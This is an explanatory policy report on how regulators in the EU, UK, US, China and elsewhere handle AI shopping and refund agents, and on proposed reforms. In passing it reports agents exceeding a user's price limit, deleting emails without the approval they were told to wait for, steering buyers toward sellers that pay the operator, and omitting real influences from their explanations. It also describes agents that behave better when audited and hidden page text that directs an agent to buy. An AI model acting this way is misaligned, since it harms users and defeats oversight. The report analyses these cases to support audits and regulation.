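Regulators have the same trouble at a larger scale. Their laws often cover foreign companies on paper. The AI Act applies to any provider that puts a system on the EU market, wherever it is based, and the CMA can act against a foreign business that targets British consumers. South Korea requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a local representative, which at least gives officials someone to contact, and China can have foreign services blocked. These powers work well against a big provider with local offices and revenue, but badly against a small shop abroad, where a regulator depends on help from its counterpart. The CMA belongs to an international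 network of consumer agencies for this purpose, but such networks tend to concentrate on practices that hurt many people.

Technical standards could make the parties easier to trace. Geopolitechs argues that countries need at least some agreement on logs and permissions because agents work across borders, and warns that China and the United States may build incompatible systems. A Chinese digital identity for an agent would help the buyer in London only if British companies and regulators could look it up.

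### The five answers side by side

The table lists the main rule in each jurisdiction as of December 2026. The discrimination column covers only ordinary purchases, and most of the jurisdictions protect more people in employment.

| | Rule written for agents | Who answers for a business's agent | Disclosure of commercial influence | Discrimination in ordinary purchases | Regulator's main power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
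| EU | None; the AI Act depends on the system's use | The business | Paid ranking and main ranking criteria | Ethnicity and sex | Fines; the maximum must be at least 4% of turnover in coordinated cross-border consumer cases |
| UK | Guidance only | The business, as for an employee | Ranking and links with suppliers, under guidance | Ethnicity, sex, disability, religion, age and others | Fines up to 10% of worldwide turnover |
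| United States | None, apart from contract formation | The business | Connections that affect credibility, under FTC guides | Mainly race and disability; more in some states | FTC orders; penalties in many states |
| China | National policy without fines | The business or provider; in tort, usually if at fault | Paid rankings and promotional reviews | Unreasonable differences in price or terms | Suspension of services; fines |
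| Singapore | Voluntary framework | The business | General ban on misleading consumers | No general law | Court orders to stop |
| South Korea | None; the AI Basic Act depends on the system's use | The business | Paid endorsements | Many grounds, mostly through recommendations | Small fines under the AI Act; large ones under competition law |
| Japan | None binding | The business | Hidden advertising, but only the seller is liable | Mainly disability | Advice under the AI Act; orders under advertising law |
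| Australia | None; regulator's advice only | The business | General ban on misleading conduct | Race, sex, age and disability | Court penalties that can exceed A$50 million |

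## Can regulators and researchers see what agents do?

Large fines deter a company only if somebody can prove what its agent did. Outsiders can often detect a bias by testing an agent many times, but the companies that build and run the agent hold most of the evidence of what caused the bias. Regulators can demand much of that evidence once they have a reason to investigate, but buyers and researchers usually can't.

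### The evidence behind one purchase

Suppose the television buyer suspects that the agent passed over a cheaper and better set because another seller paid its operator. Four kinds of evidence would help prove this. A record of the agent's actions would show what it searched for, which pages it opened and what it bought. The list of options it considered would show whether the better set was among them. The commercial terms would show whether anyone paid for the choice. The operator's instructions might tell the agent to favour sellers who paid.

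| Evidence | Who usually holds it | What the buyer can get without suing |
|---|---|---|
| Record of actions | The agent's operator; the shop and the bank hold parts of it | Chat history, order confirmation, card statement |
| Options considered | The operator, if it keeps them | Whatever the app displays |
| Commercial terms | The operator and the seller | Usually only what they choose or have to publish |
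| Operator's instructions | The operator | Usually nothing |

In the EU, the buyer can also demand a copy of their personal data under the GDPR. The copy should include their requests to the agent and probably the agent's answers, but not a contract between the operator and a shop.

Consumer regulators can demand all four. The FTC issues civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas, and the CMA can require companies to hand over information. National consumer authorities in the EU can demand relevant documents and data, and can make test purchases under a false identity. A private claimant usually has to sue first. American courts can order a company to disclose its records, but often only after a judge allows the claim to proceed, so the claimant needs a plausible case before seeing them.

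None of this helps if the company kept no records. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs for at least six months. But shopping agents are not normally high-risk, so an operator could probably delete its list of the televisions the agent rejected soon after the purchase. Data protection law gives it a reason to, because companies should not keep personal data for longer than they need it.

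### The AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the best survey of what developers publish about their agents. It covers 30 agents chosen from 95 candidates. Each agent had to work with little supervision, make at least three tool calls by itself, change things outside the chat and cope with vague instructions. It also needed a sizeable public following or a prominent developer, for example one worth at least $1 billion. The agent had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills and suitable for general tasks.

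The final list has 12 chat applications, including ChatGPT Agent; five agents that mainly operate a browser or device, such as Perplexity's Comet; and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents. These platforms matter for customer service, since a shop might use one to build its refund agent. Agents had to be generally useful to be included, so the list leaves out those that can only shop.

The researchers recorded 45 fields of information for each agent, from its price and underlying model to its safety tests. They used public sources and corrections from developers, but did not test the agents. Only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments. In the published paper, 227 of the 1,350 fields have no information. The widely quoted figure of about 200 comes from an earlier count of 198, reported in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study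 finds*.

That is 17% of all fields, but the proportion is 56% for the fields on safety, evaluation and social impact. Developers of 25 agents published no results from their own safety tests, and the researchers found no information on outside testing for 23. Only four agents had a safety report on the agent itself rather than the model inside it. This distinction matters because tools, memory and instructions can change how a model behaves.

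Ten agents gave users a detailed trace of their actions and visible reasoning, and six gave only a summary of the reasoning. Twelve had no usage monitoring or only told users when they had reached a limit. A detailed trace would help the television buyer see which pages the agent opened. The agent's explanation of its choice would be weaker evidence, because models can leave out what actually influenced them.

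For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers also found no documented practice of telling people that they were dealing with AI. Six agents used browser signatures and internet addresses that made their traffic look like a person's. The survey ended in December 2025, before the AI Act's notice duty took effect, so disclosure in the EU may have improved.

A developer with a blank field may still have done testing, but a shop choosing between two platforms can't compare their results. HubSpot says that an outside firm tested the security of *HubSpot Breeze*, one of the business platforms, but publishes neither the method nor the results. Staufer and colleagues point out that a platform's developer cannot foresee every use of an agent, and the business using it cannot inspect the model. If the agent makes a wrong refund decision, each may be able to explain only part of what happened.

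Developers also disclosed little in the first edition of the index. It covered 67 agents, and fewer than 10% of developers reported an outside safety evaluation (Kolt, 2025, *Challenges in Governing AI Agents*). The two editions used different selection rules, so comparing them can't show whether disclosure has improved.

### Why complaints reveal so little

Consumer agencies often learn about misconduct from complaints, which work badly when buyers don't know they have lost anything. If an agent made a million buyers overpay by $40 each, and one buyer in 1,000 noticed, and one in 20 of those complained, the $40 million loss would produce 50 complaints. They might concern 50 different products, and each would look too small to investigate.

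An official who repeats a complainant's request may get a different answer, because a model's output varies between runs. The operator can then truthfully say that nobody can reproduce the fault. The operator may also have changed the model or its instructions since the purchase. A screenshot can preserve an old advertisement, but outsiders can't rerun a closed model after its provider withdraws it. Most agents in the index rely on closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

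### How a paired audit works

A paired audit can separate bias from random variation. It works like the earlier bias experiments, but the auditor sends both versions of each request at the same time. To test for sex discrimination, the auditor could open matched accounts for a man and a woman and use each to ask for a gaming television under $600. Someone who does not know which account received which answer would then judge which television is better.

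Suppose the auditor runs 200 pairs. In 140 of them, the two televisions are equally good. In the other 60, the man gets the better set 42 times and the woman 18 times. If only chance were at work, each of those 60 pairs would be like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would be

$$2\sum_{k=42}^{60}\binom{60}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{60} \approx 0.003$$

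or about 0.3%. The agent's answers can vary a great deal without spoiling this test, because the variation affects both accounts. An update halfway through usually does too. Companies sometimes release updates to some users first, so the auditor should regularly swap the names between accounts. A further set of pairs with no difference at all would check that the accounts really are equivalent.

Hidden commissions are harder to test, because an outsider can't switch a commission on and off. Testers could record every shop's price for the same television at the moment of the request, and count how often the agent passes over a cheaper offer with the same delivery and guarantee. They could also set up two similar test shops and enrol only one in the agent's paid programme. The first method can show what the bias costs buyers, and the second can suggest that the programme causes it. Neither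 method reveals the operator's instructions, but the results could give a regulator good grounds to demand them.

### Banned accounts and blocked agents

Many online services forbid fake accounts, automated use or both, and a large paired audit may need both. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a US federal judge held that researchers who planned to test job sites with fictitious profiles would not commit a crime under the federal hacking law merely by breaking the sites' terms. A company can still close researchers' accounts or sue them for breach of contract. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers studying political advertising on the site.

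The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers the right to request data from very large platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, including harm to consumer protection. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Act, partly because it had obstructed researchers' access to public data. The right will extend to ChatGPT's search service in January 2027, but not to a shop's own refund agent.

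Shops can also hinder an audit by blocking agents. Staufer and colleagues report that Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action because its Comet agent did not identify itself. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for a user is like a human assistant, so rules written for automated crawlers should not apply. Blocking can distort an audit's results. If an agent never recommends Amazon, it may be steering users elsewhere, or Amazon may have blocked it.

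An operator that recognises an auditor could also make its agent behave better during the test. Volkswagen similarly installed software in its cars that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Auditors therefore have a good reason to pose as ordinary customers, even when a service's terms forbid it.

### Who investigates in the EU

On paper, EU regulators have strong powers to examine AI systems. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, national market surveillance authorities, which supervise product safety, can demand documents, inspect premises without warning, and buy a product to take it apart. For high-risk systems, they can also demand datasets and, under certain conditions, source code. The AI Office has similar powers to investigate the most advanced models.

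Suppose a French software firm builds a shopping agent on OpenAI's model, and the agent steers buyers towards sellers that pay the firm. The French market surveillance authority and the AI Office would divide supervision under the AI Act. A consumer authority would handle the misleading practice, and the data protection authority might examine how the agent profiled its users. The firm has the instructions and contracts, but OpenAI knows more about the model. If a company refuses to cooperate, the Commission can fine it, but must rely on national authorities if force is needed, for example to enter an office.

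Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that these bodies have enough experts. The AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, short of its target of 140, and some of them worked on promoting AI. The independent experts who led drafting of the code of practice wanted 200 people to implement the Act, including 100 in the AI safety unit. By comparison, METR, a private organisation with a narrower job, mainly evaluating the risks of advanced agents, had 30 staff.

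Low pay makes it harder for the EU's AI Office to recruit staff. A senior technical post there pays $52,000 to $109,000 a year, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the British government's AI Security Institute. Leading AI companies pay $241,000 to $422,000 in their European offices, and sometimes much more. These figures somewhat overstate the gap, because EU officials pay a separate EU tax instead of national income tax on their salaries. But rules that slow hiring and pressure to balance nationalities also make recruitment harder.

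The shortage matters most for testing advanced models, which also takes a lot of computing power. It is a weaker reason for leaving shopping agents untested, because a consumer authority could run the 200 pairs of television requests with a few accounts, a statistician and a modest budget.

### What companies have to report

A duty to report incidents could alert regulators to problems that nobody has complained about, but existing duties leave out most consumer losses. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A hiring agent that unlawfully rejected women could trigger a report. The €420 ticket, a wrong refund deadline and a hidden commission would not trigger one, because the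 agents involved are not high-risk and financial loss alone is not on the list.

Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents too. Both reporting duties require a causal link between the AI and the harm, which Gardhouse and colleagues say is difficult to establish for agents. If a refund agent wrongly rejects a claim, for example, the model may have misread the date, or the shop's database may have supplied an old policy. Providers of high-risk systems must investigate serious incidents, but the Act does not specifically require them to report their findings. The code of practice sets higher expectations for companies that make the most advanced models.

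Other laws require companies to report different events. Under the GDPR, a company normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator about a personal data breach that puts people at risk. An agent could cause such a breach by sending one customer's order history to another, but using that history to choose a television that is more profitable for the seller would not be a breach. California's law on frontier models requires reports of critical safety incidents, such as certain losses of control that cause death or injury.

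These duties all depend on someone recognising that an incident has happened. Steering may not produce a distinct incident, because it can be the agent's normal behaviour.

### What an agent's identity would prove

Many companies and standards bodies want agents to carry a digital identity. ChatGPT Agent already has a basic version, the only one of its kind in the AI Agent Index. OpenAI uses a secret key to digitally sign each request the agent sends to a website, and the website checks the signature against OpenAI's public key. A match shows that the request came from ChatGPT Agent, but not who the user is or what they allowed the agent to do.

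The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three lines of work: helping industry develop standards, supporting open protocols, and researching the security and identity of agents. The resulting guidelines will be voluntary.

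In a related NIST paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to link an agent's actions to a human's authorisation and how to keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. But they limit the first project to agents inside organisations and leave outside agents from untrusted sources, which many shops face, for possible later work. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. In November NIST was still seeking comments and had not settled the project's scope.

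Many people give an agent their own password. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for logging in, warned NIST that the agent's actions then look the same as the person's in every log. If the airline's records show only that the customer logged in and bought a €420 ticket, no one can tell from them whether the customer or the agent chose it.

A better system would give the agent its own identity and attach a specific permission, such as "one refundable flight, no more than €300". NIST's *Back to the Future* describes existing technical standards that allow permissions this detailed. If the order included the permission, the airline's website could reject the €420 fare automatically. If the airline accepted it anyway, the customer could argue much more convincingly that the airline knew the limit. A court could also see whether the customer had later approved a higher price.

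Even that approval might be weak evidence of what the customer wanted. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start to click "allow" without reading them. Shops also can't check agents that don't identify themselves. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing from the consultancy Public Digital, notes that an agent working inside the customer's own browser may be impossible to distinguish from the customer. He recommends spending caps, fresh confirmation of risky actions, receipts and a way to undo mistakes, because these help whether or not the service recognises the agent.

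Even a perfect identity record would not reveal a biased choice. It could prove that a particular agent bought one television for a particular buyer within a $600 limit, but it would not include the cheaper set the agent rejected or the commission its operator earned. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) argues similarly that websites will learn who is visiting but not whether to let the visitor in.

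Identification could even make steering easier, because a shop that recognises an agent can show it different prices or product descriptions. It may also expose the agent's user, a concern Flanagan (2026) raises in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* after a November meeting of internet engineers. Companies could link a person's purchases if the agent's identifier stayed the same from shop to shop. An identifier for the agent's version would be more useful to auditors, who could then see when an update had made their earlier results out of date.

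## Which reforms have been proposed, and what are the objections?

Most reform proposals concern agents that buy for consumers, because existing law already makes a business responsible for what its own agent tells customers. In the United States, researchers at Stanford want the companies behind these agents to owe their users a duty of loyalty. The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act would require an agent to ask its user before making any purchase that earns its provider a commission. Industry groups reply that existing rules are enough and that regulators should enforce them.

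### A duty of loyalty

A duty of loyalty, such as lawyers owe their clients, is a legal duty to act in another person's interest, free of undisclosed conflicts of interest. Genasci Smith and colleagues propose that the company that trains an agent's model and the company that offers the agent should both owe this duty to its users. They think creating the duty would take legislation or regulation, because the common law of agency requires that people directly control those who act for them, and users don't control the companies that run their agents.

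The duty would include at least four obligations:

1. Companies would disclose commercial ties that could influence the agent's decisions, such as referral fees and revenue sharing.
2. They would make sure the agent doesn't steer users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially undermine the users' interests.
3. They would use the data from a task only to carry out the user's instructions. Other uses, such as advertising or training models, would need informed consent.
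4. They would get the user's consent before the agent takes certain high-stakes actions or acts in sensitive fields such as finance.

The first obligation builds on the FTC's endorsement guides and would change little by itself. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure isn't enough when users never see the options an agent rejected, or have let it act without asking. A buyer who knows that the agent earns commissions still can't tell whether a commission led it to pass over a better television. The second obligation therefore applies to the choice itself. If an agent booked an expensive affiliated hotel instead of a cheaper one with better reviews, its operator could be in breach even after disclosing the affiliation.

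The third obligation could apply even when the purchase was good. A lawyer who trades shares on a client's confidential information breaches the duty of loyalty even if the client loses nothing. Genasci Smith and colleagues would apply the same principle to a company that used its shopping agent's orders to gather intelligence on competitors.

The proposed duty would apply only when an agent acts with authority the user has delegated, and Congress would start with regulated sectors such as health care and finance. The television buyer would therefore get no protection at first. Assistants that only recommend products might never be covered, although they account for most of the steering that researchers have measured.

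### Can an agent funded by sellers be loyal?

An AI agent that is free to use and earns its money from sellers is the hardest case. In a 2019 law review article about a similar proposal for online platforms, Lina Khan and David Pozen argued that a company that depends on advertising can't easily put its users first, because its directors also owe duties to shareholders, whose profits come from the advertising.

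Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that companies in health care and finance already balance duties to patients or clients against duties to shareholders. The comparison is only partly convincing, because regulators have sometimes had to ban the payments that create the conflict as well. Since 2013, for example, Britain has barred financial advisers from taking commission on most new retail investments. Officials later worried that people with small savings could not get affordable advice. A ban on agents funded by sellers might exclude people who can't afford a subscription.

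A workable definition of loyalty doesn't have to identify the best television. It can require that payments to the operator have no effect on the agent's choice. Let $v_i$ be what television $i$ is worth to the buyer, minus its price, and let $r_i$ be what the operator earns if the agent buys it. Suppose the agent picks the set with the highest value of

$$v_i + \lambda r_i$$

The agent is loyal in this sense if $\lambda = 0$. A larger $\lambda$ gives the operator's income more weight. If every shop pays a 5% commission, the operator earns €7 more on a €590 set than on a €450 one. With $\lambda = 1$, the agent buys the expensive set even if that leaves the buyer up to €7 worse off, and with $\lambda = 10$, up to €70.

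A court might not consider €7 a "material" loss, although a million such purchases could cost buyers up to €7 million. Requiring $\lambda = 0$ would avoid arguments about whether a loss is material. Someone with access to the system could test compliance by changing the commission and checking whether the agent's choices changed.

An agent funded by advertising can pass this test. If the operator shows advertisements beside the answers and earns the same whatever the user buys, $r_i$ is equal for every television, so it has no effect on the choice. But the operator still earns more if the agent keeps the user talking, and it is much harder to say how long a conversation with a loyal agent should last.

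The third obligation would also require the company to get a user's consent before using a conversation to select advertisements. If refusing meant losing a free service, many users would probably agree without much thought.

### Senator Warner's draft AI AGENT Act

In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner proposed the AI AGENT Act, which includes a limited form of loyalty to users. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, agent providers would register with the FTC, which would keep a list of trusted providers that met baseline privacy and security standards. The bill would also prohibit behaviour that benefits the agent "to the detriment of the user". In August 2026 it was still a discussion draft, and its future in the Senate was uncertain.

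The register would help a shop or a harmed customer find out which company was behind an agent. The ban on harming the user addresses steering more directly, but a regulator would still have to prove, usually from the provider's own records, that the agent had passed over a better option.

The draft also tells NIST to develop permissions that expire after a set time and that users can revoke. Genasci Smith and colleagues object that registered companies would not have to use the resulting standard. They propose making full compliance a condition of registration.

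One objection to the register is that it could become a licensing system in practice. If shops accepted only listed agents, a new provider would have to register before it could do business, and large companies could absorb the cost more easily. Supporters could answer that shops already decide which agents to admit, often by criteria outsiders can't see, and that a public standard would be fairer. Consumers would also need to know what "trusted" meant, since an agent could protect their data well and still choose whichever television earned its operator the most.

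### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The European Commission published its proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) on 11 November. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, keep its bans on misleading and aggressive practices, and add new rules for digital markets. It is not law, and Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions. The rules would apply 12 months after the act entered into force. That should be by 2030, according to the timetable cited by Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) in *Digitalregeln*, a collection of expert reactions.

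The new act would be a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, whereas the directive depends on 27 sets of national laws. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the main reason for this change is enforcement, because the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly. At present it coordinates national consumer authorities but can't itself punish a company. Under the proposal and a parallel regulation on enforcement, it could investigate large cross-border cases and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. A provider that steered shoppers in 20 countries could then face a single investigation by the Commission. Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) reports that non-EU companies would also have to appoint a legal representative in the EU.

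Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. It would cover every trader with an online interface, whereas a similar ban in the Digital Services Act covers only online platforms. A blacklist would forbid ten specific designs, including ones that make a product seem scarce or present refusing an offer as a mistake. The Commission could add to this list without a new act of Parliament.

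It is less clear whether Article 10 would protect an agent from manipulation. CERRE notes that EU law protects consumers from manipulative design but has no equivalent protection for their agents. Hidden text that tells an agent to buy a product doesn't deceive the consumer, who never sees it. A court could still decide that the text distorts the consumer's economic behaviour, especially if the law treats the agent's purchase as the consumer's own.

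The proposed limits on personalised pricing are narrow. Article 13 would ban a price based on profiling only if the price was reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knew "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer was a minor or vulnerable. Traders would not have to collect more data to find out. A shop could still charge a wealthy adult more. Article 13, like the current disclosure rule, would probably not cover an agent that showed the same adult only expensive flights.

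### When an agent would have to ask

Articles 26 and 27 deal with software that makes contracts for consumers. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by the law firm William Fry, explains that consumers would choose one of three settings when they first used an agent. They could confirm every contract, confirm only contracts that met criteria they set, such as a price threshold, or let the agent act alone. They could change the setting at any time. Before asking for confirmation, the agent would have to give the consumer key information about the contract.

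This would help the consumer whose agent bought a €420 ticket despite a €300 limit. If the consumer had told the agent to ask about anything above €300, it would have had to show them the fare and wait for an answer. Dolejš reports in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that the provider would also have to confirm the chosen setting in a form the consumer can keep. The consumer could then prove the limit even without a transcript.

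If the agent booked the flight anyway, the provider would have broken Article 26. Any breach of the new digital rules would automatically count as an unfair commercial practice, giving the consumer a clearer basis for compensation. But these duties fall on the agent's provider, so the consumer would probably still be bound by the contract with the airline.

Lawyers read the scope of these articles broadly. The proposal defines an "automated system" as software that can make decisions and take actions with legal effects for its user, without human intervention. William Fry reads this as covering both a retailer's shopping assistant and an independent agent that buys from many shops. The law firm Bristows, cited by Dolejš, thinks the definition could also cover simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules, even if the user approves every purchase. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) are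 more cautious, and say in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that how well the proposal protects consumers in relation to agents still needs study.

Even on a broad reading, Article 26 seems to leave out two kinds of system discussed earlier. An assistant that recommends books but can't order them doesn't make contracts, and a shop's refund agent doesn't make them for the customer. Article 26 also excludes financial services, one of the sectors where Genasci Smith and colleagues would start. EU financial law has its own rules on advisers' conflicts of interest, but they predate agents that can buy insurance.

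### Commissions under Article 26

Article 26 has a stricter rule for conflicts of interest. If the provider receives any payment for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest involving the merchant, the agent must disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, whatever setting the consumer has chosen. This would cover ordinary commissions, which the current blacklist does not.

The table applies Article 26 and the proposed duty of loyalty to four ways of funding an agent that buys televisions.

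| Source of income | Digital Fairness Act, Article 26 | Duty of loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| User's subscription only | May buy alone if the user allows it | No payment to disclose |
| The same commission from every shop | Disclose it and ask each time | Disclose it; no materially worse choice |
| Extra payments from some sellers | Disclose them and ask each time | Disclose them; no materially worse choice |
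| Advertisements beside the answers | Unclear; a seller that advertises may create a conflict of interest | Consent to use the user's data for advertising |

Legal 500 describes this as making autonomy "the privilege of the unconflicted". A provider that wants its agent to buy without interrupting the user would have a reason to charge a subscription instead of taking commissions. This incentive may do more good than the disclosures.

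The rule could be awkward for a retailer's own agent because the proposal's recitals treat a merchant's preferences for certain products as a conflict of interest. Read literally, this could force a supermarket's agent to ask customers before every order of its own-brand washing powder, even when they have chosen automatic delivery. Lawmakers could avoid this by letting customers approve repeat orders of the same product in advance.

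A more serious objection is that people may confirm purchases without thinking. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the digital rights group EDRi, criticises the proposal for relying on users to protect themselves and compares its off switches for addictive features to cookie banners. She does not discuss the rules on agents, but her criticism applies to them too. Labels did little to protect the e-book readers, and requests to confirm sponsored purchases might not protect people much better.

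Confirmation requests still help users catch obvious mistakes. Most people can spot a €420 fare when they wanted to pay €300, but they can't tell when the agent has left out a better television. Confirmation would be more useful if the agent also had to show the best option for which its provider received no payment. The duty of loyalty would go further by forbidding the agent from choosing a worse option, but someone would have to prove that the option was worse.

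Some consumer groups want stricter limits. The Portuguese group DECO (2025) asked for a right to human review of contracts that consumers make with AI, and for limits on automated contracts in areas such as housing, energy, insurance and telecommunications. Mistakes in these areas can be expensive and hard to undo. But many households overpay for energy or broadband because they never get round to switching, so strict limits could also block some of an agent's most useful work.

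### Rules built into protocols

Rules about what a screen must show, such as a payment button, don't work when an agent deals directly with a shop's systems. In his paper for CERRE, Busch therefore proposes "compliance by protocol", under which companies would build information duties, consent and redress into the protocols that agents use to trade.

A protocol is a set of rules for the messages that computer systems exchange. For the €420 ticket, a protocol might enforce compliance by requiring the airline's system to send the total price, the seller's identity and the cancellation terms in fixed fields, and by preventing the agent from ordering if any were missing. The agent would also have to attach the user's permission, and the airline's system would reject the order because the ticket exceeds the permitted €300. After a valid sale, the same protocol would handle cancellations and refund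 requests.

CERRE says this would make compliance largely self-enforcing, because an order that broke the rules would fail. A buyer would not have to sue to recover €120, because the wrong purchase would never happen. By comparison, a law that requires a clear payment button works only if the trader obeys it and a person looks at the screen.

One advantage of screen rules is that anyone can screenshot a misleading page and send it to a regulator, whereas the buyer can't see messages between two systems unless somebody keeps a record. Many agents still use ordinary websites, so regulators will need to police screens for some time even if protocols improve.

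A protocol can also check only what the parties send. It could reject an offer with no guarantee period, but it could not detect that a shop had entered five years for a one-year guarantee. It could require an agent to declare commissions, but a dishonest operator could enter zero. Like an identity record, it would miss the better television the agent passed over, unless it required agents to store the list of products they had considered.

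It also matters who writes the protocols. Genasci Smith and colleagues cite the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in November 2024 to connect models to outside tools and data. The first version had no built-in way to check what an agent was authorised to do. Later versions added one, but developers can leave it out. None of the main protocols requires loyalty to the user or restricts commercial use of the data, because their developers designed them to connect systems.

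Lawmakers could answer this objection by specifying what the messages must contain and leaving the format to public standards bodies. The EU's AI Act takes this approach, but late standards contributed to a delay in its duties for high-risk systems. Waiting for the market also has drawbacks. Genasci Smith and colleagues recall that early smartphone systems gave app developers wide access to users' data. Apple and Google gave users proper control only after several years, a series of privacy scandals and action by the FTC.

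The Commission's proposal takes only a small step towards Busch's idea of building information duties into a protocol. Article 27 would ease those duties when both sides of a transaction are automated, which reflects the fact that an agent doesn't need a page designed for human eyes.

### Reporting incidents

Genasci Smith and colleagues also want Congress to require companies with consumer-facing agents to report to the FTC unauthorised actions, financial damage, and major, harmful departures from a user's instructions. More serious cases would have shorter deadlines. Existing reporting duties for high-risk systems and advanced models don't cover most consumer losses.

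In February 2026, a security researcher at Meta told her agent to suggest emails to delete and wait for her approval, but the agent deleted them without waiting. A report to the FTC would have done little to help her. But if 500 users reported the same problem after one update, the agency could ask the company to withdraw the update before thousands more lost emails.

The proposal's wording could produce too many reports or too few. Suppose a company's agents make 100 million purchases a year and 0.5% cause some financial loss. If every loss had to be reported, the company would send 500,000 reports a year, most of them trivial. A high threshold would exclude the €420 ticket and nearly every other mistake consumers care about. Regulators could avoid both problems by asking for individual reports of serious cases and regular statistics on the rest, such as the rate of disputed purchases. Payment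 companies in the EU already report regular statistics on fraud.

Companies would probably still not report most steering. Genasci Smith and colleagues list an agent that books a costly partner hotel as an example of an incident, but a company would have little reason to check whether its own agent makes such choices. Regulators would therefore still have to find them by testing.

### The case for using existing law

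Industry groups argue that new rules are unnecessary. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), which represents technology companies, told the Commission that a Digital Fairness Act would duplicate existing law, which relies on broad principles so that it can adapt without constant revision. EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* reports that Apple, Google and TikTok said much the same. After the Commission published its proposal, three retail associations asked lawmakers to focus on enforcement and genuine gaps, according to EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

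These groups have an interest in avoiding new duties, but a good deal of evidence supports their argument. Existing law was enough to hold Air Canada responsible for its chatbot and Trivago for a misleading ranking. Under EU law, a false statement to a single customer can already be an unfair practice. The UK has applied its consumer law to agents through guidance, which is quicker to write than a statute and easier to correct. The Commission reviewed EU consumer law and found the existing directives still relevant and necessary, although it also found gaps.

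More enforcement of existing rules would also help sooner than a new law, which takes years. For example, a consumer authority could test a popular shopping agent this month for undisclosed paid rankings. Without such tests, a new ban on undisclosed commissions will not change much.

DIGITALEUROPE's argument is weaker where agents buy for consumers. DIGITALEUROPE says existing law already guarantees transparency and human oversight where automation is involved, but the AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems, and shopping agents are not normally high-risk. Domínguez de Olazábal also disputes that broad principles are enough. She writes that existing law often prohibited deceptive design, but the practices spread anyway because regulators had to prove unfairness through complex assessments. A specific rule, such as a duty to disclose every commission, is much easier to enforce.

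Guidance also can't create a new duty. A regulator can use it to explain that hidden commissions may be misleading, but probably can't use it to make an operator keep a record of the televisions its agent rejected.

### Acting early or waiting

Early rules may lock in the wrong design, as the EU's did with a payment button meant for a person to click. The three settings in Article 26 could also become outdated if future agents learn from experience which purchases their users want to approve. Sibony and colleagues note that the Commission could update the rules on deceptive and addictive design without new legislation, but they don't mention a similar power for the rules on agents.

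New duties can also favour large companies. If compliance costs €300,000, a provider with three million users pays 10 cents per user, while one with 3,000 users pays €100. The small provider might also depend on commissions because it has no paying subscribers yet, so its agent would have to interrupt users more often.

But large companies can also gain from a lack of rules. Amazon obtained a preliminary injunction against Perplexity's shopping agent, but an American appeals court vacated it in August 2026. Legal 500 explains that, on the evidence so far, the court treated the user who directs the agent as the person accessing Amazon's systems under the federal hacking law. The ruling helps independent agents, but it doesn't require Amazon to give them access, so shoppers there may still have only Amazon's own agent, even if it has conflicts of interest.

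Busch accepts that acting too early has risks, but argues that waiting is now riskier. The Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act arrived after a few platforms had already become dominant, when intervention was difficult and expensive. The market for shopping agents has not reached that point. To avoid holding back useful agents, he would apply lighter rules to an agent that asks before each step than to one that buys on its own. He would also distinguish independent agents from those built into a marketplace or operating system.

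Busch is not a neutral observer of the Digital Fairness Act. Dolejš reports that the Commission's impact assessment cites his work on agents. In 2025, Busch warned that the act would risk being outdated on arrival if it ignored agents, according to *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI* (Tamim, 2025). He has since welcomed the proposal as closing gaps left by the AI Act and the Digital Services Act.

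The small number of purchases that agents make today can be an argument for waiting another year, since few people will lose money in that time, or for acting now, while few businesses would have to rebuild their products. CERRE cites estimates that agents could handle 10% to 20% of online purchases by 2030. The Digital Fairness Act may not fully apply until then, even though the Commission has already proposed it.
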